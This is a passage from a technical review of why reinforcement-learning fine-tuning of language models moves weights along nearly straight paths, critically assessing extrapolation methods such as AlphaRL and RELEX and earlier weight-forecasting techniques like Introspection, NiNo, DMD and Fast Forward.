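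Suppose 2 of 8 answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes every token of the right answers more likely and every token of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to the advantage. Clipping limits how much any one update can change these probabilities. As *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out, comparing answers to the same question automatically adjusts for its difficulty, but the model learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same reward.

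This training signal is very noisy. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so GRPO penalises a correct step if the final answer is wrong, and rewards a mistake if the model corrects it later. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) splits each GRPO update into an average direction, noise from the answers the model happens to write, and noise from errors in their advantages.

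### How straight the paths are

Wang and colleagues measured R² over time in 13 training runs, 12 with reinforcement learning (RL) and one with SFT. The models had between 1.5 and 32 billion weights. The RL runs used GRPO or one of two similar algorithms, mostly on mathematics. The table compares the runs with a random walk without drift.

| | Median R² of weights | Share of weights above 0.7 | Median R² of token log-probabilities |
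|---|---|---|---|
| 12 RL runs | 0.73 to 0.87 | 70% to 82% | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| SFT run | 0.43 | 26% | 0.34 |
| Driftless random walk | 0.43 | about 25% | 0.43 |

The SFT figures for the weights match the random walk. If every weight in the RL runs had the same ratio of drift to noise, medians of 0.73 to 0.87 would mean that the drift over a whole run was roughly one to two times the accumulated noise. The weights would then follow a real trend, but with substantial noise around it.

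The SFT run is a poor control because it differs from the RL runs in more than its training signal. It used a different base model and different data, and its learning rate was 0.001, whereas most of the RL runs used 0.000001. It can't show that SFT in general produces less linear paths than RL.

Independent GRPO runs look less linear. *RISE* (2026) analysed displacements from the starting weights in Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion weights. The first component held 68.2% of the variance, and the first three held about 87%. A driftless random walk would give higher figures, 81% and 93%. *RISE* attributes the shortfall to curvature in the path and describes linearity as only approximate and local. Noise that shifts individual checkpoints without accumulating could also lower the first figure.

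In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) measured the leverage of weight changes, which is their effect on the model's next-token probabilities divided by the effect of a random change of the same size. In released models, RLVR had moved the weights by only about 0.1% of their norm, but in directions with a leverage of roughly 400 to 1,500. SFT had a leverage of about 5, and long stretches of pretraining had a leverage of about 1.

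During the RLVR stage of OLMo-2-1B, leverage stayed between 480 and 620 from step 200 to step 2,600. In Shiromani's own runs, it stayed fairly steady under GRPO but fell as the weights moved under SFT. Leverage would be constant along a straight path, but also along a path that turned from one direction to another equally consequential one.

### Do noisy rewards make the path straighter?

Wang and colleagues attribute the linearity to noise in the rewards, which obscures rare or subtle patterns. The model then learns mainly from patterns that appear often in successful answers, which keep moving the weights in the same direction.

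They first tested three other explanations:

- **Small changes.** Weights that changed by more than 5% still had an average R² above 0.7. Raising the learning rate tenfold left the median almost unchanged, at 0.835 instead of 0.845, although accuracy fell.
- **The optimiser.** Replacing AdamW with plain SGD without momentum gave a median of 0.810.
- **Earlier SFT.** A run that started directly from the base version of Qwen3-8B had a median of 0.868, the highest of all.

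So none of these factors is necessary for a high R². One would also expect the learning-rate result from a fixed drift with independent noise, because a higher learning rate multiplies both by the same amount.

Their theorem supports only part of the explanation. Let p be the share of answers that are right, and let s(y) be the gradient of the log-probability of answer y. The argument has three steps:

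1. The expected GRPO gradient is the average of each answer's advantage times s(y).
2. Because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, s(y) averages to zero over the model's answers. The expected gradient is therefore √(p/(1 − p)) times the average of s(y) over the right answers. This step is exact in their simplified version of GRPO, which uses the overall success rate instead of each group's.
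3. If training is lazy, s(y) hardly changes while the weights stay near their starting values. The average over the right answers then also stays close to its starting value, which gives a fixed direction.

This derivation covers only the expected gradient, not noise. The fixed direction comes from the lazy-training assumption, which may fail, as the fine-tuning experiments showed. The theorem's guarantee also weakens as the weights move farther and as s(y) varies more among right answers, because both increase the error bound.

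The noise-injection experiment is more direct. Wang and colleagues ran ordinary SFT but reversed the sign of the loss for randomly chosen tokens, so that training made those tokens less likely. This raised the median R² from 0.426 to 0.582, and reversing the sign for whole passages instead raised it to 0.568. As they added more noise, R² rose to a peak and then fell.

So noise can make a path look straighter, but both values remain well below those of the RL runs. Reversing a quarter of the signs also halves the average gradient, so the model learns more slowly, and slower learning can also straighten the path. If a weight approaches its final value exponentially, without any noise, its R² over ten time constants is 0.48. If it learns half as fast, so that the same run covers only five, its R² is 0.74. A noise-free SFT run with a lower learning rate would help separate the two effects, but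 Wang and colleagues don't report one.

They considered reducing the noise in RLVR itself by estimating each token's value separately, but this would have required too many extra answers. Larger groups or batches would test this with less compute. If noise causes the linearity, reducing the noise should make the path less straight. Their runs vary the batch size and the number of answers only when the model also changes, so they don't isolate the effect of noise.

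### Other reasons for a steady path

GRPO's formula may itself keep the weights moving at a steady speed. Suppose a model can give only two answers, one right and one wrong, and gives the right one with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a single score. SFT on the right answer raises z at a rate of 1 − p. GRPO raises it at a rate of √(p(1 − p)) on average, ignoring clipping and chance differences between groups.

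| Probability of the right answer | Speed under SFT | Speed under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.4 |

SFT slows down as the model improves, but GRPO hardly does, even without noise, because dividing by the standard deviation strengthens the signal when most answers are right or most are wrong. Adam would reduce the difference, since it also rescales the gradients. The lazy-training theorem would predict that the speed quadruples as p rises from 20% to 80%, because it treats s(y) as fixed. For the right answer in this example, s(y) is 1 − p, which falls by a factor of four over that range.

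RLVR may also require only small changes to what the model already does. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) compared models before and after RLVR at the 10% of positions where their predictions differed most. Even there, 89% to 99% of the trained models' top choices were already among the base model's top three. A model that starts so close to its target is more likely to stay in the linear regime.

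There are exceptions, particularly at the start of an answer. After RLVR on instruction-following tasks, the most likely first word in an answer to a mathematics problem was one that had ranked about 15th in one base model, with an average probability of 1.9%, and about 18th in the other, with an average probability of 0.4%.

### Why the outputs also move linearly

To track how the outputs changed, Wang and colleagues had the base model write 64 solutions to each of a set of competition problems. They fed this fixed text to every checkpoint and recorded the log-probability of each token. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely, while "earlier" and "alternatively" became less likely. The tokens that changed most tended to have the highest R², though one would expect some such correlation even in random walks.

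The outputs could still change nonlinearly because of the quadratic term described earlier, ΔWΔx·t². The ratio of this term to the linear term, W₀Δx·t, is roughly the relative change in the weights. If RLVR changes the weights by 0.1%, the ratio is about 0.1% for a change in a random direction. With a leverage of 500, the outputs respond about 22 times as strongly as they would to a random change, but multiplying the ratio by 22 still gives only about 2%.

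In the layer that Wang and colleagues examined, most of the change in the output came from W₀Δx, the original weights applied to the change in the layer's input. Each layer therefore mainly passes on small changes accumulated in the layers below it.

A token's log-probability can still deviate from a linear trend when the token becomes very likely, because a log-probability can't rise above zero. Wang and colleagues therefore extrapolate the logits, the unbounded scores that the model converts into probabilities.

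### Two meanings of "rank-1"

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai and colleagues look at the total change to one weight matrix at one checkpoint. Its singular value decomposition is

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

They keep only the first term, a rank-1 update matrix. Wei and colleagues study a different property, a rank-1 trajectory, in which the changes at all checkpoints are multiples of one fixed matrix.

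A straight trajectory and a rank-1 update matrix are separate properties, and neither implies the other. If ΔW at time t is t times the 2 by 2 identity matrix, the trajectory is straight and has rank 1, but the update matrix has rank 2. If the columns of ΔW are (cos t, sin t) and (0, 0), the update matrix has rank 1 at every checkpoint, but the trajectory is a circle.

Cai and colleagues scaled the first term up to the size of the whole update and added it to the base model. Across their RL-trained models, this recovered an average of 99.17% of the reasoning performance. In one typical RL run, the unscaled term had only 19.3% of the update's norm, so scaling moved the model about five times as far in this direction as training had. The recovered performance suggests that the direction is useful, but not that training changes almost nothing else.

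With SFT and ordinary distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger one's answers, the rank-1 versions reached only 2.5% and 1.5% of the fully trained models' accuracy on a mathematics test. Scores this low suggest that the modification broke the models. The updates were about a thousand times larger than in reinforcement learning, and scaling concentrated all that change in one direction. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

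Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, tested what the discarded part of the update does. They kept only the scaled rank-1 update in four models trained only with RLVR. Fifteen of 16 scores for instruction following, general knowledge and safety fell by 2.6 to 7.2 percentage points. The rank-1 update thus preserves mathematical ability better than it preserves the rest of the model's behaviour.

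In another experiment, Ye and colleagues replaced the accumulated update with its rank-1 part every 10 steps of training. The model earned lower rewards on the training problems but did almost as well on test problems. They suggest that much of what was discarded only fits the training set.

They also argue that rank-1 dominance follows from the form of the gradient, since each token contributes a rank-1 matrix. But an average of many such matrices can have any rank, and SFT gradients have the same form. A better explanation may be that many small interventions are enough to produce the gains. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) reports that training very low-dimensional changes can reproduce the gains of RLVR, in tests limited to mathematics and code.

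### AlphaRL

Cai and colleagues use the rank-1 update matrices to shorten training. Their method, AlphaRL, scales the vector σ₁u₁ of each matrix at early checkpoints and fits a linear relationship between the scaled vector and the model's accuracy. It then solves for the vector that would correspond to the target accuracy.

The fit has far more predictors than checkpoints, since each vector typically has thousands of entries and the runs have at most a few hundred checkpoints. Partial least squares limits overfitting by combining the entries into a single variable, but Cai and colleagues calculate R² on the same checkpoints they use for the fit. As shown earlier, a driftless random walk would have an R² of about 0.99 against steadily rising accuracy, so their average of 0.914 is not evidence of linear movement. Their R² also measures the relationship with accuracy rather than with time.

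The predicted models' accuracy is better evidence, because an arbitrary direction would be unlikely to improve it. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks for Qwen3-8B-Base after 40% of training. DAPO is a variant of GRPO, and RLOO is another algorithm that compares several answers to the same question.

| Algorithm | Checkpoint at 40% | With AlphaRL | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.3 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
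| GRPO | 45.3 | 49.4 | 51.5 |
| RLOO | 46.4 | 48.5 | 50.8 |

AlphaRL closes 99%, 66% and 47% of the remaining gap. The reported speed-up of up to 2.5 times comes from skipping the last 60% of training. However, the method expresses accuracy as a share of the fully trained model's accuracy and sets the target to 1. That accuracy is unknown until the run finishes, so in practice one would have to guess it. The fit also uses scores on MATH-500, a mathematics test that is part of the evaluation.

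Cai and colleagues also tested AlphaRL on a model that learned simplified poker by playing against itself. Applied after 40% of training, the method raised the model's win rate from 43% to 59%, compared with 65% at the end of the run. Applied after 60% of training, it gave an accuracy of 81% on MATH-500, compared with 77% for the fully trained model. The second result is useful if it holds up, but it is four points too high as a forecast of the run's final accuracy.

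### RELEX

Wei and colleagues' method, RELEX, uses the path of each matrix over time and doesn't need accuracy scores. For each weight matrix, it works as follows:

1. Subtract the starting weights from the weights at every observed step, and write each result as a long vector D_t.
2. Find the direction v that best describes all these vectors, using a singular value decomposition.
3. Calculate the position along this direction at each step, c_t = D_t·v.
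4. Fit a straight line c_t ≈ at + b by least squares.
5. Set the weights at a later step T to the starting weights plus (aT + b)·v.

The calculation takes little compute because there are few observed steps. With 75 steps, the decomposition needs only a 75 by 75 table of inner products, however many weights the matrix has.

Wei and colleagues trained three Qwen models with GRPO for 500 steps on MATH, a set of competition math problems. They compared the trained models' final accuracy with the accuracy of RELEX and a simpler method from Wang and colleagues, which draws a line through two checkpoints.

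| Model | Before RLVR | Full training | Line through two checkpoints | RELEX | Share of training observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 71.5 | 70.4 | 71.6 | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0 | 85.5 | 82.8 | 85.6 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9 | 88.5 | 87.2 | 87.4 | 20% |

RELEX practically matches full training on the two smaller models and comes within 1.1 points of it on the largest. Even with 5,000 test questions, the standard error of a score near 71% is about 0.6 points, so the differences of 0.1 points can't be distinguished from noise.

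Most of the improvement comes early. With 75 observed steps, the predictions for step 100 already score 67.8, 79.6 and 83.7, and extending them to step 500 adds 3 to 6 points. That is still useful, but much less impressive than predicting the whole gain from 15% of the run. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) also reports a fast start in another RL run, where one accuracy score rose from 42.8 to 69.3 in 30 steps but reached only 74.1 by step 80. Accuracy can therefore level off even if the weights keep moving steadily.

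Wei and colleagues argue that projecting onto one direction removes noise that extrapolation would otherwise amplify. Using five or ten directions gave slightly lower accuracy on the smallest model. Extrapolating with a cubic curve gave an accuracy of only 0.1% at step 500. A small neural network beat the straight line at two of the five target steps, scoring 70.5 against 70.1 at step 300 and 72.1 against 71.6 at step 500. These differences are too small to settle which is better, but they don't support the claim that nonlinear models bring no gain.

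The best observation window also depends on the model. The table shows the accuracy of models extrapolated from the first 50 or 125 steps.

| Model | Steps observed | Predicted step 500 | Predicted step 750 | Predicted step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 125 | 70.9 | 71.7 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 50 | 84.1 | 82.5 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 125 | 83.7 | 73.8 | 50.9 |
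| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50 | 84.7 | 57.4 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 125 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 85.6 |

The paper's abstract describes continued improvement when extrapolating from 50 steps to 1,000, but all three models get worse between 750 and 1,000. For the 4-billion-weight model, observing more of the path makes the forecast less reliable. This suggests that the main direction changes during training, because observing more of a fixed line with random noise should make the forecast more reliable. Choosing a good window requires testing the predicted models.

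### The predicted weights are not the trained weights

For the smallest model, Wei and colleagues also report how well the predicted and real displacements from the starting weights agree in direction, and how much longer the predicted one is. The table also includes original calculations of what RELEX would produce from a driftless random walk.

| | Cosine, step 100 | Cosine, step 500 | Length ratio, step 100 | Length ratio, step 500 |
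|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real run | 0.72 | 0.35 | 1.26 | 2.70 |
| Driftless random walk | 0.78 | 0.35 | 1.17 | 2.47 |
| Straight path at constant speed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The real run looks much more like the random walk than the straight path. If the reported averages are typical, RELEX's predicted weights for step 500 are about 2.5 times as far from the real weights as the starting weights are. RELEX therefore predicts the weights less accurately than assuming that training doesn't change them.

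The coefficient's R² of above 0.98 gave little warning of this, because a random walk would reach 0.958.

Yet the predicted model performs as well as the real one, which a random walk could not explain. The weights probably contain a small consistent drift that produces most of the gain in accuracy, along with much larger movements that have little effect. Extrapolation amplifies both. Suppose the unwanted part of the prediction is 2.5 times as long as the real displacement, but has a leverage of 1 while the real displacement has a leverage of 500. Its effect on the model's outputs, measured in the same way as leverage, would then be only about 1% as large. Because the unwanted part comes from real training noise, it probably affects the outputs more than a random change would, which would help explain why accuracy collapses when extrapolation goes too far.

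Test accuracy is therefore stronger evidence than a high R² that the early direction is useful, but it is not evidence that later training follows that direction. The weights may have drifted more consistently in the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, partly because several of those runs were longer and drift accumulates faster than noise.

### Alternating training and extrapolation

Wang and colleagues first extrapolated a whole model from two checkpoints. They extended the line through the checkpoints at steps 0 and 300, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, peaked at about step 900. Beyond that, errors in the estimated direction outweighed the gains.

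To limit these errors, they alternated between real and extrapolated steps. In one schedule, each cycle had 20 steps of ordinary RL followed by 100 extrapolated steps, which continued the average movement of those 20. This schedule reached 38% accuracy on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, while standard training needed 1,100, or 6.1 times as many. To reach 40%, a schedule with 100 real and 100 extrapolated steps per cycle needed 900 real steps, and standard training needed only 1.6 times as many.

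For the 38% target, the run had about 1,080 steps in total, so an extrapolated step replaced about one real step. For the 40% target, it had about 1,800 steps, while standard training would have needed about 1,440, so an extrapolated step replaced only about 0.6 of a real one. The two targets are less than one problem apart, so small changes in accuracy can shift these ratios substantially.

After the same number of real steps (200, 400, 800 or 1,200), models trained with the method also averaged 1.0 to 2.1 percentage points higher than models trained the standard way, across three mathematics tests and one programming test. On the programming test alone, they scored higher at two of these step counts and lower at the other two.

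A higher learning rate might produce some of the same savings. In a cycle with 20 real and 100 extrapolated steps, the weights move by six times the sum of the 20 real updates. If the updates didn't depend on the current weights, 20 steps at six times the learning rate would give the same result. Wang and colleagues reject this because individual gradients correlate at less than 0.03 with the main direction, so larger steps amplify the noise. When they raised the learning rate tenfold, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 42% to 32%.

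Extrapolation could plausibly still work better. The model stays in nearly the same place during the 20 small steps, so some of the noise averages out before the large movement. But a tenfold increase is more than the method's factor of six. Wang and colleagues also trained a model at three times the usual learning rate, but they report only its R², not its accuracy. Without accuracy results at moderately higher learning rates, it is hard to say how much of the saving is due to extrapolation.

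### Late-stage collapse

Long RLVR runs can become unstable. In entropy collapse, the model puts almost all its probability on a few tokens, so its answers become too similar for it to learn much by comparing them. Wang and colleagues found that the weights stopped moving linearly near this point. They don't know whether the collapse causes the loss of linearity or comes after it. If linearity is lost first, a falling R² over recent checkpoints could serve as a warning.

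Extrapolating the logits is one way to avoid late-stage training. Wang and colleagues used it to raise the average score on four benchmarks to 46.7%, from 44.8% with standard RL. They suggest that it continues the earlier improvement without the damage from late training. But the best distance to extrapolate varies between tasks, and choosing it requires validation data. When Wei and colleagues compared five methods using only the first 15% to 20% of training, extrapolating the logits gave the lowest MATH accuracy for all three models.

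*Steepest Paths First* suggests another limit. In its RL run, later training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, rather than enabling it to solve new ones. Extending an early direction might reproduce that kind of improvement, but there is less reason to expect it to produce abilities that appear only after further exploration.

### How far the evidence extends

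Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and code, in open models with at most 32 billion weights. The main exceptions are Cai and colleagues' poker experiment and an instruction-following run by Wang and colleagues, in which the weights had a median R² of 0.811. Wei and colleagues tested only three models from the Qwen family, and only with GRPO. They also mention a rival method, NExt, whose developers argue that even the main direction need not evolve linearly.

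The runs are also short, typically a few hundred to somewhat more than a thousand steps. Shiromani's measurements on OLMo-2-1B extend to 2,600 steps, but they concern leverage and don't show that the path is straight. Wang and colleagues expect that if the training problems change during a run, the path will have several straight segments instead of one. They have not tested this, and their theorem assumes that the mix of problems stays fixed.

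## Can training steps be skipped by forecasting the weights?

RELEX and AlphaRL replace the rest of a reinforcement-learning run with one long extrapolation. Most other forecasting methods make shorter jumps during ordinary training and return to gradient steps after each one. On small networks, these shorter jumps typically reduce the number of steps needed to reach a given loss or accuracy by 10% to 50%. There is little evidence that they would save as many steps in large, well-tuned runs.

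### The arithmetic of a jump

Suppose, as before, that each step changes a weight by a fixed drift μ plus independent noise of typical size σ. We watch m steps and use them to skip the next n.

1. Over the m steps, the weight moves by mμ, plus noise of about σ√m.
2. Dividing this movement by m gives an estimate of the drift, with an error of about σ/√m.
3. The jump multiplies the estimate by n. It moves the weight by nμ, plus an error of about nσ/√m.
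4. Real training would also have moved the weight by nμ, but with noise of only σ√n. The jump is therefore √(n/m) times as noisy as the steps it replaces.

If we watch 100 steps and skip 400, the jump is twice as noisy as training through those 400 steps. Watching for longer reduces the noise, but requires the drift to keep its direction for longer.

Ordinary training after the jump can remove much of the error. The valley-shaped loss ½γx₁² − x₂ from earlier gives an example, with γ = 100, a learning rate of 0.001 and a start at (0, 0). After 100 steps, the weights have moved 0.1 along the valley, and we assume noise has also pushed them 0.1 up its side. A jump of 400 steps adds four times each movement, which puts the weights at (0.5, 0.5). The table compares what happens next with and without the jump, ignoring further noise.

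| Gradient steps afterwards | Loss without the jump | Loss with the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 12.00 |
| 10 | −0.05 | 1.01 |
| 20 | −0.11 | −0.34 |
| 40 | −0.14 | −0.54 |

The loss rises sharply at first because the jump carries the weights far up the side of the valley. Each gradient step then removes 10% of that sideways error, and after 17 steps the run with the jump has a lower loss than the run without it. The run keeps the jump's progress along the valley, which would have taken 400 gradient steps.

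This example is favourable because the valley is straight and its sides are steep. In general, an error in a direction with curvature λ takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to fade, where η is the learning rate. Errors in moderately curved directions can therefore build up if the next jump comes too soon.

### Forecasters trained on earlier runs

Sinha, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017), in *Introspection*, trained a neural network to forecast each weight separately. The network takes a weight's starting value and its values after 40%, 70% and 100% of the steps so far, and forecasts the weight's value after twice as many steps. It has only 40 hidden neurons and learned from about 800,000 weight histories, all from a single MNIST training run.

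The same forecaster also worked on other networks and datasets. With two or three jumps, a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 85.7% accuracy after about 28,000 steps instead of 40,000. The saving was smaller for AlexNet, a larger image classifier. On ImageNet, AlexNet took 179,000 steps instead of 196,000 to include the right label among its top five guesses for 72% of images.

Sinha and colleagues made four jumps in the AlexNet run, between steps 120,000 and 160,000. If the forecasts had matched the real weights at twice the current step number, each jump would have skipped at least 120,000 steps. The four jumps together saved 17,000 steps, so the forecasts were useful but did not reproduce later training.

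Accuracy often dropped just after a jump and recovered within a few SGD steps, as the loss does in the valley. Sinha and colleagues attribute the drop to forecasting each weight separately. Jumps very early in the AlexNet run tended to make the final network worse.

They also tried fitting a straight line to each weight's history. When they extended the line to more than 1.1 times the current step, training diverged after two or three jumps. A trained forecaster can avoid this by learning to make shorter jumps for noisy weights. If drifts vary from weight to weight with a typical size of μ, the best linear forecast multiplies the straight-line jump by

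a²/(a² + 1), where a = μ√m/σ

The best jump is half the linearly extrapolated length when drift and noise are equally large over the observed steps, and a fifth of the extrapolated length when the noise is twice as large as the drift.

Jang, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Boost Training by Periodic Nowcasting Near Future Weights*, forecast less far ahead and at regular intervals. Their Weight Nowcaster Network (WNN) takes a weight's values from the last five epochs and forecasts its value five epochs ahead. Training then continues for five epochs before the next forecast. The forecaster is still small, at about 5,000 parameters, but it needed far more training data than Introspection did. Jang and colleagues collected weights from 30,000 epochs of training, using six families of image classifier on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They report that WNN also saves time on tasks it was not trained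 on.

Both methods forecast each weight from its own past alone, although its future also depends on the neurons around it. *Accelerating Training with Neuron Interaction and Nowcasting Networks* (Knyazev, Moudgil and colleagues, 2024) introduced NiNo, a method that also uses information about those neurons. NiNo represents a network as a graph in which each neuron is a node and each weight is an edge. A graph neural network passes information between connected neurons and then forecasts all the weights together.

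Reordering the neurons in a layer does not affect these forecasts, as long as the graph reflects the network's real symmetries. Building such a graph for a transformer takes some care, because a neuron in an attention layer can be swapped only with others in the same head. Earlier graphs did not include this restriction.

NiNo uses five checkpoints that are 200 steps apart, so it makes a forecast every 1,000 steps. It can predict the weights at several future steps at once. Knyazev and colleagues use long jumps early in training and shorten them as the weights settle, whereas early jumps harmed AlexNet in the Introspection experiments.

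To train the forecaster, they trained 1,000 networks on four small tasks and saved about 1.6 million checkpoints. These runs took roughly 15 million steps, although the largest network had only 1.6 million weights. They trained WNN on the same data and also tested a simple line fit, which needs no training data. The table shows the average reduction in steps needed to match Adam. The averages for each group of tasks were calculated for this report from the published results.

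| Method | Four tasks used to train the forecasters | Five other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Line through the last five checkpoints | 30% | 25% |
| WNN | 28% | 26% |
| WNN with better scaling and shrinking jumps | 42% | 38% |
| NiNo with the earlier graph | 37% | 37% |
| NiNo | 51% | 48% |

The line fit did as well as WNN. Knyazev and colleagues suggest that WNN may have learned a very simple rule despite all its training data. More than half of the improvement from WNN to NiNo came from scaling the weights layer by layer and shortening the jumps over time, neither of which uses the connections between neurons. Using the connections also helped, but only with the right graph. On one small language model, NiNo saved 13% of the steps with the earlier graph and 49% with the corrected one.

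The five other tasks involved networks with at most 3.4 million weights. On larger GPT-2-style models, NiNo saved about 40% of the steps with 7 million weights and 15% with 29 million. It saved about 30% on a Llama-style model with 111 million weights, although its training data included no models of that design. With NiNo, the Llama-style model reached the baseline's final perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, after about 10,000 steps instead of 14,000. NiNo therefore transfers to somewhat larger and different models, but these three results show no clear trend with size.

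### Forecasting the end of a run

A forecaster with a longer horizon could in principle skip most of training. Shou, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, call this "farcasting". Their single-layer model forecasts a whole sequence of later values for each weight from only its first and latest values. They argue that the latest weights matter most because each gradient step starts from them.

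The errors grew quickly as the forecasts reached further ahead. For a linear regression trained with SGD, a forecast of the next 180 steps from the first 21 recorded points had a mean squared error about 25 times larger at step 200 than at step 40. The largest of these tests used DistilBERT, a language model with 67 million weights. The forecaster was fitted to the first half of one 60-step fine-tuning run and tested on the second half, so the test does not show whether it transfers to another run.

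They measured errors in the weights but did not report how accurate the DistilBERT models with forecast weights were, or how many training steps were saved. Without those figures, a low weight error is hard to interpret, because most weights barely move during fine-tuning. At two of the four horizons they tested on DistilBERT, a version that used only the latest weights did better than the version that also used the starting weights.

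Shou, Ding and Gao (2025), in *Gradient Flow Matching for Learning Update Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, instead train a forecaster that takes the current weights and the time and outputs a velocity, which is how fast and in what direction the weights should move. The forecaster then follows these velocities step by step to the end of training.

The first test was a regression with two weights, a slope and an intercept. The correct slopes varied around 2 and the correct intercepts around 1, each with a variance of only 0.01. The forecasts had a mean squared error between 0.013 and 0.021. Always guessing 2 and 1 would give an error of about 0.01 averaged over the two weights, or 0.02 summed over them. Removing every observation except the starting weights raised the forecasting error only slightly. The test therefore gives little evidence that the method learned to forecast individual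 runs.

A harder test used image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Several methods learned from 60 runs of each type of network, then forecast the final weights of other runs from their first five snapshots. The table shows the loss of the forecast networks. Assigning equal probability to all ten classes would give a loss of 2.30.

| Method | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
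| Introspection | 2.37 | 2.23 |
| Farcasting from two values | 2.38 | 2.23 |
| WNN | 3.61 | not tested |
| Gradient flow matching | 3.37 | 1.12 |

Every forecast for the convolutional networks was worse than guessing. WNN had the smallest weight error of the methods tested on them, but its networks had a higher loss than Introspection's. This can happen because a small error in a steep direction raises the loss more than a large one in a flat direction. A forecaster that minimises squared error also tends towards the average of the possible outcomes, and the average of several good networks can be a bad network, as the experiments on loss barriers showed.

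Gradient flow matching did much better than the alternatives on transformers. But the comparison does not include the loss of the fully trained transformers, so we cannot tell how much of the training the method replaced.

### Fitting a linear map between checkpoints

Another family of methods needs no earlier runs. Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) looks for one matrix A that turns each checkpoint into the next:

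w(i + 1) ≈ A·w(i)

Applying A repeatedly forecasts later checkpoints. Unlike a straight line, the forecast can bend, slow down and settle at a limit.

This makes it well suited to the model with two weights at the start of the report, where x = e^(−10t) and y = e^(−t). Three points on that path, at t = 0, 0.1 and 0.2, determine A. The map then gives the exact weights at t = 1, where the loss is 0.07. Extending a straight line through the last two points to t = 1 gives a loss of 14.9. DMD works here because gradient descent on a quadratic loss applies the same linear map at every step. *Learning Linear Embeddings for Non-Linear Network Dynamics with Koopman Message Passing* (2023) found that plain DMD could also capture the training of a linear regression.

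If a network has N weights, the matrix A has N² entries, far too many to determine from a few checkpoints. In practice, DMD finds a small number of patterns in the recent checkpoints and estimates how each one grows or shrinks. *Accelerating Training in Artificial Neural Networks with Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2020) does this layer by layer and discards the weaker patterns to filter out noise.

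Long forecasts are very sensitive to errors in the growth factors. If a pattern is constant but DMD estimates that it grows by 2% per step, the forecast is 7.2 times too large after 100 steps. With a straight-line forecast, the error caused by a wrong slope grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

Koopman operator theory extends the idea to nonlinear systems by describing them through functions of their state that change linearly even if the state does not. In theory, this may require infinitely many functions. *Learning Linear Embeddings for Non-Linear Network Dynamics with Koopman Message Passing* trains a neural network to find a useful finite set, and reports a clear advantage over plain DMD when the network whose weights are being forecast is nonlinear.

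Good forecasts do not always require such complex methods. *Optimizing Neural Networks via Koopman Operator Theory* (2020) closely predicted the weights of small networks during training with Adadelta, an optimiser related to Adam, but most of the weights were already following nearly straight lines when the forecasts began. The paper also reports success in a case where they were not.

These methods tend to fail as networks grow. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Differential Training Guided by Training Dynamics*, attribute this to accepting every forecast, however unreliable. Their method, PDT, uses DMD to forecast all the weights τ epochs ahead but accepts a forecast for a weight only if it passes two tests:

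- The forecast moves the weight further than the ordinary optimiser would in one epoch, but at most τ times as far.
- At every step of the forecast, the weight moves in the same direction as under the ordinary optimiser.

All other weights take their ordinary update. Across several image classifiers and optimisers, Wang, Tang and colleagues found that PDT reached the baseline's best loss in 10% to 40% less time, including the time spent making and checking the forecasts. Accepting a random selection of forecasts did not work and could make training unstable.

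The two tests also limit what PDT can do. An accepted weight moves in its usual direction, between one and τ times as far as usual, as it would if its learning rate were temporarily increased. In a toy example from the paper, gradient descent took 53 steps to minimise a function of six variables, PDT took 27, and gradient descent with the learning rate tripled for three of the variables took 25.

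### Repeating the last step

*Fast Forwarding Low-Rank Training* (Rahamim, Saphra and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler method for fine-tuning language models. After every six ordinary steps, Fast Forward repeats the last change to the weights, checking the loss on 32 validation examples each time. When the loss stops falling, ordinary training resumes.

A repeated step takes little computation because it needs no gradients. Under the paper's assumption that a gradient takes twice as much computation as running the model, checking 32 examples takes a twelfth of the computation of a training step on 128 examples. The check also protects against bad jumps, since it measures the loss directly and does not rely on the weights following a line.

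In tests with LoRA on three datasets and four models with 1.4 to 8 billion weights, Fast Forward matched the test loss of five epochs of ordinary training with 41% to 87% less computation. In a longer run with the smallest model, it saved 56% of the computation and ended with a slightly lower loss. Repeating steps helped most early in training.

In standard fine-tuning, which trains the full weight matrices, even one repeated step raised the loss. Fast Forward does not depend on the small number of directions that LoRA provides. Its savings grew as LoRA's rank increased from 1 to 64, and it still saved 74% of the computation in a smaller model when the rank was as large as the weight matrix allowed. The fact that LoRA trains only the attention matrices does not explain the difference either, because standard fine-tuning of those matrices alone failed in the same way. Rahamim and colleagues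 conclude that the extra matrices LoRA adds must be responsible, but they do not explain how.

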